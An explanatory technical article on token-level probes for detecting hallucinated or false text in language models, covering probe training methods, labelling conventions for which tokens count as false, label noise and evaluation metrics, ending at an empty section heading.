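# Failure modes of token-level falsehood probes: where localisation misfires and why

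## What a token-level falsehood probe is and how one is trained

A token-level falsehood probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state at each token (a word or word fragment) and scores how likely that token is to make the text false. In the sentence "The capital of France is London", a probe that works as intended gives "London" a high score and every other token a low one. People build these probes because language models hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible text that is false or that the source they were given does not support. In a long answer, the false details are mixed with many true ones, so a verdict on the whole answer does not show where the errors are. Fact-checking systems that look up each claim on the web can find them, but one sentence may need dozens of searches and model calls. A probe needs only one small calculation per token and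 can run while the model is still writing.

Here, "false" describes the text, not any intention behind it. A model can write a wrong date without deceit, and a probe trained on wrong dates learns at best to detect them.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common short word is usually one token, while an unusual name or a number may be split into several, such as "20" and "02" for "2002". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list using its old values and the lists of other tokens. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 24 layers and 896 numbers in each hidden state. Models with seven or eight billion parameters have around 30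 layers and roughly 4,000 numbers in each hidden state.

In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Suppose two answers to a question about the French capital both begin "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is", and one ends in "Paris", the other in "London". Their hidden states are identical up to and including "is", so no probe can score that part differently in the true answer and the false one. The error can't show before "London", and some errors show only after the wrong word. In "The human heart has two chambers", the wrong word is "two", but the error can't show until "chambers", because the sentence could still have ended truthfully with "atria".

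The model also computes every state after "London" partly from "London", so the states of later tokens can hold a trace of the error even when those tokens are true. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes hidden states in such models as strongly conditioned on the preceding text. Carry-over occurs when the trace of an error raises the score of a true token.

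### The linear probe and four ways to train it

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make p high on examples with label 1 (false) and low on examples with label 0. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which is −log p for an example with label 1 and −log(1 − p) for one with label 0, so a confident mistake adds far more to the error than an uncertain one. Because there are hundreds or thousands of weights and often few examples, most researchers add a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) to keep the probe from fitting noise.

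The formula is the same whatever the probe is for. Whether its scores say anything about location depends on the training examples, and there are four obvious ways to make them:

- The mean probe learns from the average of all hidden states in a statement, with one label for the statement.
- The last-token probe learns from the final token's hidden state only, again with one label per statement.
- The shared-label probe treats every token as an example of its own and gives each one the label of the whole statement.
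- The token-label probe also treats every token as an example, but each token has its own label, so that in a false statement only the false words get a 1.

Mean and last-token probes are statement-level probes. You can still apply their weights to each token and colour the text by score, but training does not determine what those scores should be. For the mean probe, w·(average of h) + b equals the average of (w·h + b) over the tokens, and training constrains only that average. One very high token score can give the same average as slightly raised scores across the whole statement. In a 40-token statement, raising the score of a single false token raises the average by only a fortieth as much.

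Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, quantify this dilution by comparing averaging with max pooling, which keeps each feature's largest value across the text. If each feature is active on a share α of the tokens, then under a mild condition on the size of the hidden states, the squared training signal is at least 1/α² times as large under max pooling as under averaging. For features active on a tenth of the tokens, it is at least 100 times as large. On long factual answers, their detector outperformed probes fixed to a single position, but it gives one verdict per answer and does not identify which tokens are false.

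A last-token probe avoids the dilution because the model's attention has already gathered information from the whole statement into the final hidden state. But the probe is trained only on final tokens, so its scores on other tokens are extrapolations. The shared-label probe has a worse problem, which is that its training labels contradict each other. "Located on the Seine River" opens both a true answer with label 0 and a false answer with label 1, and its hidden states are the same in both. With balanced data, the best possible score for such a token is 0.5, and most tokens are like this. Separate token labels remove the contradiction because the shared opening gets 0 in both answers, but someone has to label every token as false or not, and false tokens are rare.

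### A trial on a small model

A short experiment from 2025 tested all four methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The aim was to produce scores that a monitor could use. A monitor is a person or a second model that watches a model's output and decides which passages to question. Scores from existing probes tended to rise and fall throughout a text or to be high across a whole passage, and a monitor can't tell from either pattern where to look.

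Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer. Many wrong answers combined a true detail with a false one, as in the Seine example; another gave geology instead of seismology as the study of earthquakes. The researcher then sent around 150 of the wrong answers, already split into tokens, to the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, which marked each token as neutral or false. Tokens in correct answers automatically received a 0. Haiku left out tokens in about a tenth of the cases and marked no tokens as false in about three tenths, even though the answers were wrong by design. After these cases were removed, about 100 labelled question-answer pairs remained.

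The probes take as input the hidden state after layer 12, halfway up the network. The researcher trained them using logistic regression with an L2 penalty, gave extra weight to the rare false tokens, and held out a fifth of the data for testing. The researcher also used that fifth to choose the strength of the penalty, which slightly inflates the test results.

The mean and last-token probes classified whole statements about equally well, and the shared-label probe did badly. The token-by-token scores from the mean and last-token probes were spread across the answer. Looking only at the mean probe's highest-scoring token did not help, since it tended to be the same token in the correct and the wrong answer. By contrast, on most of the held-out examples that the researcher displayed, the token-label probe marked the decisive wrong word and left the rest near zero, although it failed on an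 example involving Warsaw and another involving Sofia. These few examples were loosely picked, so they show that such a probe can localise falsehoods but are little evidence of how often it does.

The researcher also used the token scores to classify whole statements. The token-label probe did this better than the mean probe, even though it was trained on 114 labelled statements and the mean probe on more than 600. The two probes had different test sets, so luck may account for some of the gap.

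The probe's scores sometimes rose on words that had nothing to do with the error, often numbers. The probe also repeatedly gave false alarms where the question met the answer, because the researcher had left out the space after the question mark, which produced an unusual token. Parts of names and of other multi-token words sometimes scored high when they should not have. Haiku had labelled such words inconsistently, and the probe may have learned that inconsistency. All of these failures could come from the data, and a probe with 896 weights can easily learn accidental associations from about 100 pairs.

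The probe worked only partly on a few factual statements outside the question-and-answer format. The text was also off-policy, meaning that Claude wrote it rather than Qwen, the probed model. A monitor would normally process on-policy text, which the probed model writes itself.

The researcher named one check missing from the experiment, which matters for any claim about localisation: shifting all labels by one token and retraining the probe. The state after a false word still carries information about that word, so a probe might learn to flag the next token just as easily. In that case, the clean pictures would show that a linear probe can learn to fire at whatever position its labels specify. If the shifted probe did clearly worse, that would be a reason to think the model represents "this word is false" at the word itself.

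### Hallucinated entities in long answers

Sky CH-Wang and colleagues had already trained linear probes on token labels in 2024, to find text that departs from a source document. According to *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), these probes marked unsupported spans in summaries better than expert human annotators did. A span is a run of consecutive tokens that an annotator treats as one unit. The main work on facts about the world, where there is no source document to compare against, is *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025).

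They labelled entities (names, dates, places, quantities and citations) because an entity has clear edges, whereas a claim usually needs rewriting before anyone can check it, and the rewritten version no longer matches the original tokens. To get text full of entities, they used LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long factual answers, and their own LongFact++, which is about ten times larger and covers specialist topics, biographies, research citations and court cases. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then extracted the entities from the answers, looked each one up and labelled it supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two labels counted as hallucinated. The team discarded any span that did not match the original text exactly. In a check of 50 spans, a human annotator agreed with the labels 84% of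 the time.

Their probe uses the same linear formula, with the hidden state taken 95% of the way up the network, which is layer 76 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. What differs is the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. The typical annotated span is five tokens long, and often only one or two of those tokens are wrong. In "born in 2002" the error may lie in "02" alone. A loss that demands a high score on every token of the span therefore teaches the probe that "born" is false. Obeso and colleagues mix two terms:

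L = (1 − ω) · Σ(tokens i) cᵢ · CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σ(spans s) CE(yₛ, highest p in s)

CE is the cross-entropy from above and y is the label. The left-hand sum runs over all tokens. Each token inside an annotated span takes the span's label, and each token outside every span (a background token) takes the label 0. The weight cᵢ is 10 inside spans and 1 outside, because the many background tokens would otherwise dominate the sum. The right-hand sum has one term per span, computed from the span's highest-scoring token.

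Suppose the probe gives the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the span is hallucinated. Before weighting, the token-by-token cross-entropy is about 6.3, nearly all of it from the low scores on the three harmless tokens. The span-max cross-entropy is only about 0.1, because one high score is enough. For a supported span, the span-max loss pushes down whichever token scores highest, so every token in the span has to score low to keep the loss small.

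During training, ω moves from 0 to 1. The token-by-token term comes first because it gives a clear training signal for every token's score. The span-max term later lets the probe concentrate on the tokens that carry the most information. As ω approaches 1, background tokens drop out of the loss, so by the end of training their scores stay low only to the extent that the earlier phase lowered them. The span-max term also doesn't depend on which token in a hallucinated span has the highest score, so a peak on "born" reduces the loss as much as an equal peak on "02".

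The team also trained a stronger variant with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which inserts small trainable matrices into a network's layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The matrices sit in all the layers below the probe and train together with it, so the model's hidden states shift to make hallucinations easier to detect. Unlike training a linear probe alone, this also changes what the model writes. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA training with no constraint on the outputs lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities (a KL penalty) raised the score to 71.2% and barely reduced detection performance.

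### Measuring a probe

To compare detectors, Obeso and colleagues give each entity the score of its highest-scoring token (the span-max rule) and measure how well these scores separate hallucinated entities from supported ones. They report AUC and recall, and here they compute both over entities rather than tokens. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false item scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Recall is the share of false items that the detector flags. It depends on the threshold, which they set so that the false-alarm rate, the share of true items flagged, is 10%.

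The rival methods read the model's uncertainty from its output. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and perplexity how improbable it found the token it wrote. Semantic entropy is more expensive: it has the model continue the text ten times from just before the entity, groups the continuations by meaning, and measures how far they scatter. The results on LongFact were:

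| Method | AUC, Llama-3.1-8B | Recall at 10% false alarms, 8B | AUC, Llama-3.3-70B | Recall at 10% false alarms, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 36% | 0.71 | 30% |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 29% | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 27% | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 59% | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 68% | 0.90 | 72% |

These are large gains over the alternatives, and the linear probe achieves most of them with little extra computation. But the best probe still misses more than a quarter of the hallucinated entities while flagging one supported entity in ten. The team considers this too unreliable for production, partly because a system that withholds the answers the probe marks as doubtful also withholds about half of its correct answers.

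The AUCs also measure an easier task than localisation, because the annotator has already marked the entities and the probe only has to rank them. A high score on any one token in an entity is enough. The AUC ignores background tokens, so a probe could reach 0.90 and still give many of them high scores. If the error is a wrong relation between real entities, there may be no entity to score. The AUC also does not measure detection delay, the number of tokens between the start of a falsehood and the alarm, which matters if the alarm is meant to stop the model mid-sentence.

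### Non-linear probes

A small neural network might detect falsehoods better than a single weighted sum. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of weighted sums with non-linear steps in between, on entity annotations of the same kind. They report an AUC of 0.95 on LongFact, against 0.90 for a linear probe. The gain was larger on the trivia questions of TriviaQA (0.92 against 0.83), but the linear probe was slightly better on the medical questions of HealthBench. At a 10% false-alarm rate per token, the MLP's recall on LongFact was only slightly higher, at 70% against 69%. These figures can't be compared with those in the table above, because they count single tokens instead of entities. The accuracy figures in the same results are identical to the AUCs, presumably by mistake, and are best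 ignored.

The case for using anything more complex than a linear probe to judge whole answers is weak. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, probed the last token of paired true and hallucinated answers in three models. They found that a well-regularised linear probe, with an average AUC of 0.952, matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs. Most of the signal lay along the line from the average true state to the average hallucinated one, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports linear and MLP probes within 0.01 AUC of each other in all twelve combinations of model and dataset it covers. Lee and colleagues think the MLP advantage that Liang and Wang found depends on the setting. That seems plausible, because the last token of an answer is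 always the same kind of position, while a token-level probe must handle commas, surnames and digits, and one fixed direction may not suit them all.

A classifier can also look at neighbouring tokens. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, split each false span into its onset token, where the falsehood begins, and the continuation tokens that follow. They compared a plain MLP that scores each token alone with models that read the whole sequence of hidden states, up to one built on the language model BERT. The heavier models were not reliably better. On text from the small model SmolLM2, the MLP and the BERT version reached almost the same F1 on onset tokens, 0.35 and 0.33. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged tokens that are false. On text from the larger Mistral-7B, the MLP found 26% of the onsets and the BERT version only 7%,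 but that test contained just 57 onset tokens. Each result comes from a single training run.

Their results also show that token-level AUC can be misleading. On SmolLM2's text, the MLP had an onset AUC of 0.90, similar to the entity results above. Yet only about a third of the tokens it flagged as onsets were onsets, and it found only 39% of the onsets present. Onsets made up 2.4% of the tokens, so false alarms on a small share of the other tokens were enough to outnumber the hits.

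A single token-level probe has to use one score both to locate checkable entities and to predict whether they are hallucinated. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate probe for each job. The first goes token by token and marks where each entity begins and ends, and the second uses the hidden states across that entity to predict whether it is hallucinated. Both use attention, so they can weigh earlier tokens. The team at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, found this division critical to reliable detection.

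Some token-level detectors are not probes. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) train separate language models to read finished text and score its tokens, without access to the hidden states of the model that wrote it. Results from such detectors are evidence about how hard the task is, but only indirect evidence about what a hidden state contains.

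### What localisation requires

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that hidden-state probes perform worse when classifying individual tokens than when judging a whole response. A probe that localises must give high scores to the tokens that make the text false and low scores to all others, including the true words beside the error and the background words that the entity tests leave out. Its scores must also stay about the same when only the wording or the subject changes. For example, "London" should score about as high in "France's capital city is London" as in "The capital of France is London", and so should "Quito" in "The capital of Peru is Quito".

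## Which tokens make a statement false

In "The capital of France is London", almost any annotator would mark "London" as the false token. That looks like a plain reading of the facts, but it takes an extra step:

1. Only a claim can be true or false. "London" alone claims nothing, so it is neither.
2. A single token seldom makes a claim. It contributes to one, together with the rest of the statement.
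3. When a statement is false, changing any one of several tokens can make it true. "The capital of England is London" is as true as "The capital of France is Paris".
4. So the facts settle that the statement is false, but not which of its tokens should get the label 1. For that, the annotator needs a convention, a rule for picking tokens out of a false statement.

A one-word answer is an exception to the second premise, because the question supplies the rest of the claim. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which some sentences support better than the sentence about France does.

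### Hard cases

"Sydney is the capital of Australia" can be corrected in at least three ways by replacing a single word. You can change "Sydney" to "Canberra", "is" to "isn't", or "Australia" to "New South Wales". A question can favour one of these corrections. After "What is the capital of Australia?" the mistake is "Sydney", and after "What is Sydney the capital of?" it is "Australia". In a long answer about Australian history, there may be no question specific to this sentence, so the annotator has to guess which word to mark.

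"Canberra is not the capital of Australia" is also false, and deleting "not" makes it true. But the sentence could still have turned out true after "not", for example by continuing "the largest city in Australia". An annotator who checks names one at a time will find that Canberra and Australia both exist and that Canberra is in Australia, and may not mark any token.

The natural way to correct "The human heart has two chambers" is to replace "two" with "four". But after "two", the sentence could still have ended truthfully with "atria". Labelling "two" as 1 in the "chambers" sentence and 0 in the "atria" sentence would therefore be contradictory, as the labels were for the shared-label probe.

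The Sydney sentence is a relational error because both places are real and only the relation between them is wrong. Obeso and colleagues had trouble with longer relational errors. They told Claude to extract only the entity, and to accept it only if it was also right in the context of the sentence and the prompt. Most spans were short, but about one in ten had 13 tokens or more. Many of the long ones were clauses, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy is real, so if the claim is false, the error is in who was elected or when. Every token in such a span gets the span's label, including "to" and "the". The dataset therefore mixes two conventions, one for wrong entities and a wider one for wrong relations. Obeso and colleagues accept this because a strict entity rule would miss the relational errors.

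### Four conventions

These cases suggest four rules. An annotator can mark the smallest repair, the whole entity, the whole clause, or the point of no return, which is the first token after which no continuation makes the statement true.

| Convention | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" | "The human heart has two chambers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest repair | "Sydney", "is" or "Australia" | "not", "Canberra" or "Australia" | "two" or "chambers" |
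| Point of no return | "Australia" or the full stop | "Australia" or the full stop | "chambers" or the full stop |
| Whole entity | "Sydney" or "Australia" | "Canberra", "Australia" or nothing | "two" or "two chambers" |
| Whole clause | every token | every token | every token |

The smallest repair is useful to an editor, who wants to know what to change. But a statement may have several smallest repairs, and the number of tokens in each depends on how the model splits words. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-2-7B splits "Tuesday" into three tokens while Mistral-7B keeps it whole, so a wrong "Tuesday" counts as three false tokens in Llama and one in Mistral.

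Labelling the point of no return never gives identical hidden states opposite labels, because whether a true continuation exists depends only on the text so far. Taken strictly, though, the rule is nearly useless, because almost any sentence can still become true until the full stop. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" can continue "'s most populous state", and "The heart has two chambers" can continue "that receive blood". An annotator would have to assume that the statement ends at the first place where it could, which puts the label on "Australia" and "chambers".

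Obeso and colleagues chose to label whole entities because they are easy to find and look up. But when a statement puts two real entities in a false relation, this rule doesn't determine which one to label false. It also can't label "not", which isn't an entity. Labelling whole clauses covers both cases, but it marks as false many words that are just as common in true clauses. For example, "Sydney is the" would be labelled false in "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and true in "Sydney is the largest city in Australia".

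A probe can sometimes flag a token before the sentence is settled as true or false. The hidden state at "two" also determines which words the model is likely to write next. If the model nearly always continues with "chambers", a probe trained on the model's own text can learn to flag "two" because a false statement is likely to follow. This may be useful as an early warning, but the score then reflects what the model will probably write, and the sentence can still turn out true.

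### What the convention does to a score

Take the span "born in 2002", split into the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02". Suppose the person was born in 2001 and the annotator has labelled all four tokens false. A probe that fires only on "02" has a precision of 1, because the one token it flags has the label 1. Its recall is 1/4, because it leaves three labelled tokens unflagged. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum:

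F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4

The same probe scores a full hit under the span-max rule. The probe's F1 would be 1 if the annotator had marked only the smallest repair, "02".

| Probe fires on | F1, all four tokens labelled false | F1, only "02" labelled false | Span-max rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "02" | 0.4 | 1 | hit |
| all four tokens | 1 | 0.4 | hit |
| "born" | 0.4 | 0 | hit |

The probe that fires only on the wrong digits and the probe that fires on the whole span swap ranks when the labels change. If all four tokens are labelled false, firing only on "02" scores no higher than firing only on "born". The span-max rule gives the same result for both of these probes and for the one that fires on the whole span. A low token-level F1 can therefore mean either that the probe missed the error or that it marked the error more precisely than the annotator did, and the only way to tell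 is to look at the highlighted text.

### Does it matter that no convention is correct?

One could object that this means localisation errors aren't real errors. If nothing in the world makes "Sydney" rather than "Australia" the false token, then a probe that flags "Australia" when the label is on "Sydney" has only departed from a labelling convention, not made a factual mistake.

Even so, a monitor can use a fixed convention for which tokens to flag. A spell checker underlines the whole of "recieve" although only two letters are out of order, and this doesn't confuse readers because it always underlines whole words. People reading a probe's highlights likewise need them to follow the same rule from one sentence to the next. Some failures are errors under all four conventions, such as flagging a neighbouring true sentence or flagging nothing in "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

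Training and test labels have to follow the same rule, however, and public datasets follow different ones. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) brought six human-annotated datasets into one format and found that annotators tended to mark minimal spans in some and broad spans in others. In summaries, annotators had marked 3% of the words in RAGTruth and 47% in another dataset. Huang and Lane attribute the gap partly to the guidelines and partly to the models that wrote the text. A detector fine-tuned on RAGTruth reached an F1 of 0.84 on its summaries, but only 0.36 and 0.32 on summaries from two other datasets. The texts and error rates also differ, so it is unknown how much of that drop comes from the change in labelling rules. None of the detectors in the benchmark uses hidden states, but a probe trained on one of these datasets and tested on another would face the same mismatch.

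The labelling conventions also differ in what a probe can learn from them and in which uses they suit. A monitor that stops the model mid-sentence needs a label at the first token at which the statement's truth can be decided, while a person checking a finished report may prefer labels on whole clauses. A convention should at least be stable, and beyond that the choice should depend on the intended use.

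### Tokens with no truth value yet

Many tokens in a statement come before it can be judged true or false. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", these are the words before "Latvia". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, call them the pre-actualised part of the statement and "Latvia" the actualised part. They argue that most truth probes rest on three flawed assumptions, all of which affect how pre-actualised tokens score.

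One assumption is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line, so whatever is not true must be false. This leaves out unfinished statements and statements the model has no evidence about. Another is that labels based on the world match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never included the name Bissau may have no internal signal that it is false. A score of 0.5 is then ambiguous, because it can reflect the model's uncertainty or a probe that can't separate the cases. The last assumption is that the signal is at the final token, which is often just a full stop.

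Token labels avoid the last of these problems, but any probe with one score still has the problem of placing true, false and undecided tokens on a single line. A falsehood probe should give a low score to both "Paris" in a true sentence and "The" at the start of any sentence, though only "Paris" completes a true claim. Giving both a low score doesn't cause problems for a monitor that looks for errors, but giving confident scores to undecided tokens such as "The" does.

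Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show this happening in a case study on Llama-3-8B. They used a mean-difference probe, which subtracts the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones and scores new states along the resulting direction, after correcting for how the states spread. They trained it on the last tokens of statements about cities, then applied it to every token. The probe gave confident scores to words such as "the", "city" and "of". In one example, where other text followed the statement, the probe correctly rated the statement false at the full stop (0.39, where 1 means true), but the score at the closing question mark was 0.95. The probe also gave confident scores to some words in a sentence that made no factual claim.

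These few examples come from one layer of one model and from a last-token probe used outside its training, so they are weaker evidence about a probe trained on thousands of background tokens labelled 0. A broader test by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad points the same way, with the same limit. Across 16 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets, probes trained on last tokens were less accurate when they read every token than when they read only the last one. When the probe reads every token, the highest score in the statement determines its classification, so a high score on "the" can override the score on the token that matters.

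### Three classes and bags of tokens

The proposed remedy, a probe called sAwMIL, sorts statements into true, false and neither. Statements in the last class use made-up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago", because no model can have learned facts about them.

The probe also learns from bags of tokens, a method known as multiple-instance learning. A bag holds the hidden states of all the tokens in one statement, and only the bag has a label. For the detector of falsehood, a positive label means that at least one token carries the signal, and a negative label means that none does. Training takes three steps:

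1. A linear classifier learns to separate positive from negative bags by their most telling tokens.
2. The highest-scoring tokens in the positive bags get the label 1, provided that they lie in the actualised part. All other tokens get 0.
3. A new linear classifier learns from these token labels.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train one such detector for each class and combine the three outputs into probabilities that sum to 1.

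The remaining part, conformal prediction, decides when the probe should abstain. It measures how badly each label fits as (1 − (p − q)) / 2, where p is the label's probability and q is the highest probability among the other labels. Suppose the probe gives 0.7 to false, 0.2 to neither and 0.1 to true. The misfit is then 0.25 for false, 0.75 for neither and 0.8 for true. The method keeps a label only if more than about a tenth of the correct labels in a held-out set had a misfit at least as large. The kept labels include the right one at least 90% of the time on average, if the new statements resemble the held-out ones. The probe abstains unless exactly one label is kept.

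Adding abstention was not enough to fix the mean-difference probe, which still confidently classified most of the city statements with invented names as true or false. sAwMIL did better, and in the case study its detectors fired on the actualised words but not before them. It also beat a three-class probe trained only on last tokens in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. Its directions for true and false were far from opposite, which supports the case against a single axis running from true to false.

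The clean localisation is partly due to the recipe, though. In step 2, only tokens in the actualised part can get the label 1, and the researchers knew where that part began because they had written every statement from a template, such as "The city of [city] is located in [country]". This too is a convention, and it assigns the truth value to the object of the sentence. It selects "Australia" in the Sydney sentence, and in negated sentences it also selects the object, never "not". The convention is hard to apply to free text, where nobody has marked where each claim becomes decidable, and the datasets contain only simple English statements about two things.

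A steering experiment suggests that the probe had learned more than the template. The researchers shifted the hidden state just before the object along each probe's truth direction, then compared how the probability changed for the correct object and for a random string of the same length. The standardised difference was 0.44 for sAwMIL and 0.16 for the mean-difference probe. Another probe reached 0.41 but classified statements poorly, so a strong effect on the output does not prove good localisation.

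The "neither" class covers finished claims about unknown things, so it doesn't solve the problem that early tokens pose. "The city of Riga is in" is an unfinished claim about a known thing. sAwMIL has no class for this case and relies on all three detectors giving low scores.

### How noisy the labels are

Annotators make mistakes even when the convention is fixed. Obeso and colleagues found 84% agreement between Claude and a human annotator, but they compared only 50 spans, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. They also checked only spans that Claude had extracted, so they couldn't detect errors that Claude overlooked.

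To find missed errors, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages as dialogue and insert known errors into them, 904 in 100 texts. Claude caught 729, or 80.6%. It correctly labelled every span it extracted that contained an inserted error, so the errors it missed were all ones it had not extracted. Their tokens would enter the training data as background, with the label 0. Obeso and colleagues point out that background tokens have a low weight in training, which limits the damage. Claude also labelled 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. It had been instructed to be sceptical and to choose "insufficient information" when in doubt, and that verdict counts as hallucinated. For obscure facts, the label 1 may therefore mean only that a search found no support.

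This matters more when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of a text's 100 entities are false. At these rates, Claude would label about 29 as hallucinated, of which 16 are false and 13 are true. A probe that made no mistakes would then seem to miss 44% of the hallucinated entities. If half the entities were false, it would seem to miss only 16%. The labels may be less accurate than these figures suggest, because facts from Wikipedia are easier to check than whatever a model makes up.

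A second annotator made little difference to the probe's measured accuracy. When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers that Claude 4 Sonnet had labelled, the AUC of the probe on Llama-3.1-8B went from 0.910 to 0.923. But both annotators come from the same company, so they may well make the same labelling mistakes.

Human labels are also noisy. In SHAM-Bench, Huang and Lane used GPT-5-mini to extract the unsupported passages from texts with 10,066 human-annotated spans. It found at least part of 7,542 of them (74.9%), but its spans often began or ended in different places from the annotators'. Those that were too long had an average of 23 extra words, and those that were too short missed an average of 31. Its average F1 was 0.69 for identifying the right sentences and 0.50 for the right words.

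That left 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini had missed entirely. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, sorted them by cause and attributed 64% to labelling errors, which include spans the source did support, fair paraphrases and stray fragments. That is about 1,600 spans, or 16% of all the spans humans had marked. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, and a model may be biased towards the answers of a closely related one. However, the 16% excludes any labelling errors among the other spans, which GPT-5.4 did not examine.

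Many projects mix human and machine labels. The monitor in LEMON reads attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, instead of hidden states. For its labels, Bar-Shalom and colleagues used RAGTruth's human annotations for three models and had Qwen2.5-32B annotate the output of three others. Their better variant averaged an AUC of about 0.73 on the models with human labels and 0.66 on those with machine labels. Label quality could explain the gap, but so could differences between the models. The monitor also groups tokens into windows of eight and counts a window as hallucinated if any token in it is, so every error is marked as at least eight tokens long.

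### Graded labels

If annotators disagree about which token is false, the label can record the disagreement. Min and colleagues did this for solutions to maths problems. Four language models acted as critics, each reading every solution several times and marking the wrong passages. A token's label is the share of readings in which a critic marked it, averaged over the critics, with more weight for those that agreed better with a stronger reference. The detector, a separate language model rather than a probe, learns to predict these fractions. The same labels would work for a probe, since cross-entropy with a label of 0.75 is lowest when the score is 0.75.

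The critics differed a great deal. On wrong solutions from one standard set, their F1 against the reference labels ranged from 0.44 to 0.71, although they left more than 98% of the tokens in correct solutions unmarked. Some of the low scores must come from errors that a critic missed altogether. But the reference labels were an average of those from the two strongest models, GPT-5 and o3, and even these models scored only 0.87 and 0.82 against it.

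For the Sydney sentence, graded labels might be 0.75 on "Sydney" and 0.25 on "Australia", which fairly records how readers divide. But a label of 0.5 can mean either that half the critics thought the statement was true, or that all of them thought it false and half placed the error elsewhere. A monitor should treat these cases differently, because in the second the statement certainly needs correcting.

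Min and colleagues also discard the gradation when testing. To compute F1, they turn the reference labels back into yes or no and count a token as false only if its label is above 0.5. If GPT-5 marked only "Sydney" and o3 only "Australia", each token would get exactly 0.5, so neither would count as false even though both models had found the error.

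## True tokens flagged beside false ones

Suppose a model writes "The capital of France is London, a city on the Thames. The country's currency is the euro." A good probe flags "London". It may also flag "Thames", since the Thames runs through London but not Paris. A flag on any other word, such as "is" just before the error or "euro" a sentence later, is a false alarm.

The position of a false alarm narrows down its cause. The error "London" can't have raised the score at "is", because the hidden state there doesn't depend on it. It may have raised the score at "euro", whose hidden state depends on "London", but there could be other causes.

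### Flags before the error

A flag on "is" is at best a prediction that the model will name the wrong capital. If the model does so in 3 out of 10 continuations from that point, the flag comes before a true statement in the other 7.

Labelling whole spans can cause a probe to flag true tokens beside false ones. A word like "born" is labelled 1 in false spans and 0 in true ones, and if the preceding text doesn't show which kind of span it is in, the score that best fits the labels is the share of such spans that are false. In the answers that Prasad and colleagues collected from Google's Gemma-3-12B, the grader found 34.5% of the entities unsupported or impossible to verify. With labels like these, token-by-token training would push the score of a harmless opening word to about 0.35, well above what it should be.

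The model's doubt about the question is another possible cause. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) interfered with questions but left the answers unchanged to find out where a probe's signal comes from. Across twelve models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions, they trained logistic-regression probes to judge each answer from the state of a single token. In one experiment they blocked all later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?" They call the cases where the probe's verdict flipped question-anchored and the rest answer-anchored. Sorting the cases this way itself produces part of the contrast between the two groups in this experiment.

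Token patching is a more independent check. The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with one from another question. If "Peru" replaces "South Carolina", the answer "Columbia" becomes false, although its tokens haven't changed. The probe's prediction flipped more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones. In both groups, patching the subject had more effect than patching random tokens. A change in the question alone can therefore change a probe's score on later text.

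Luo and colleagues also ran these experiments with probes that read the token just before the answer, such as "is" in "It is Columbia", and found the same two groups. A score at "is" can only come from the question, the opening words and whatever the model is about to write.

However, answer-anchored cases were more common for obscure subjects, which fits the doubt explanation badly because doubt should be greatest there. If an unfamiliar subject raised the score, hiding the subject should have changed the verdict. So the question can influence early scores, but the idea that doubt causes this is still a guess. Each probe also gave only one score per answer, so these experiments don't measure how often a token-level probe fires too early.

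### Four causes of flags after the error

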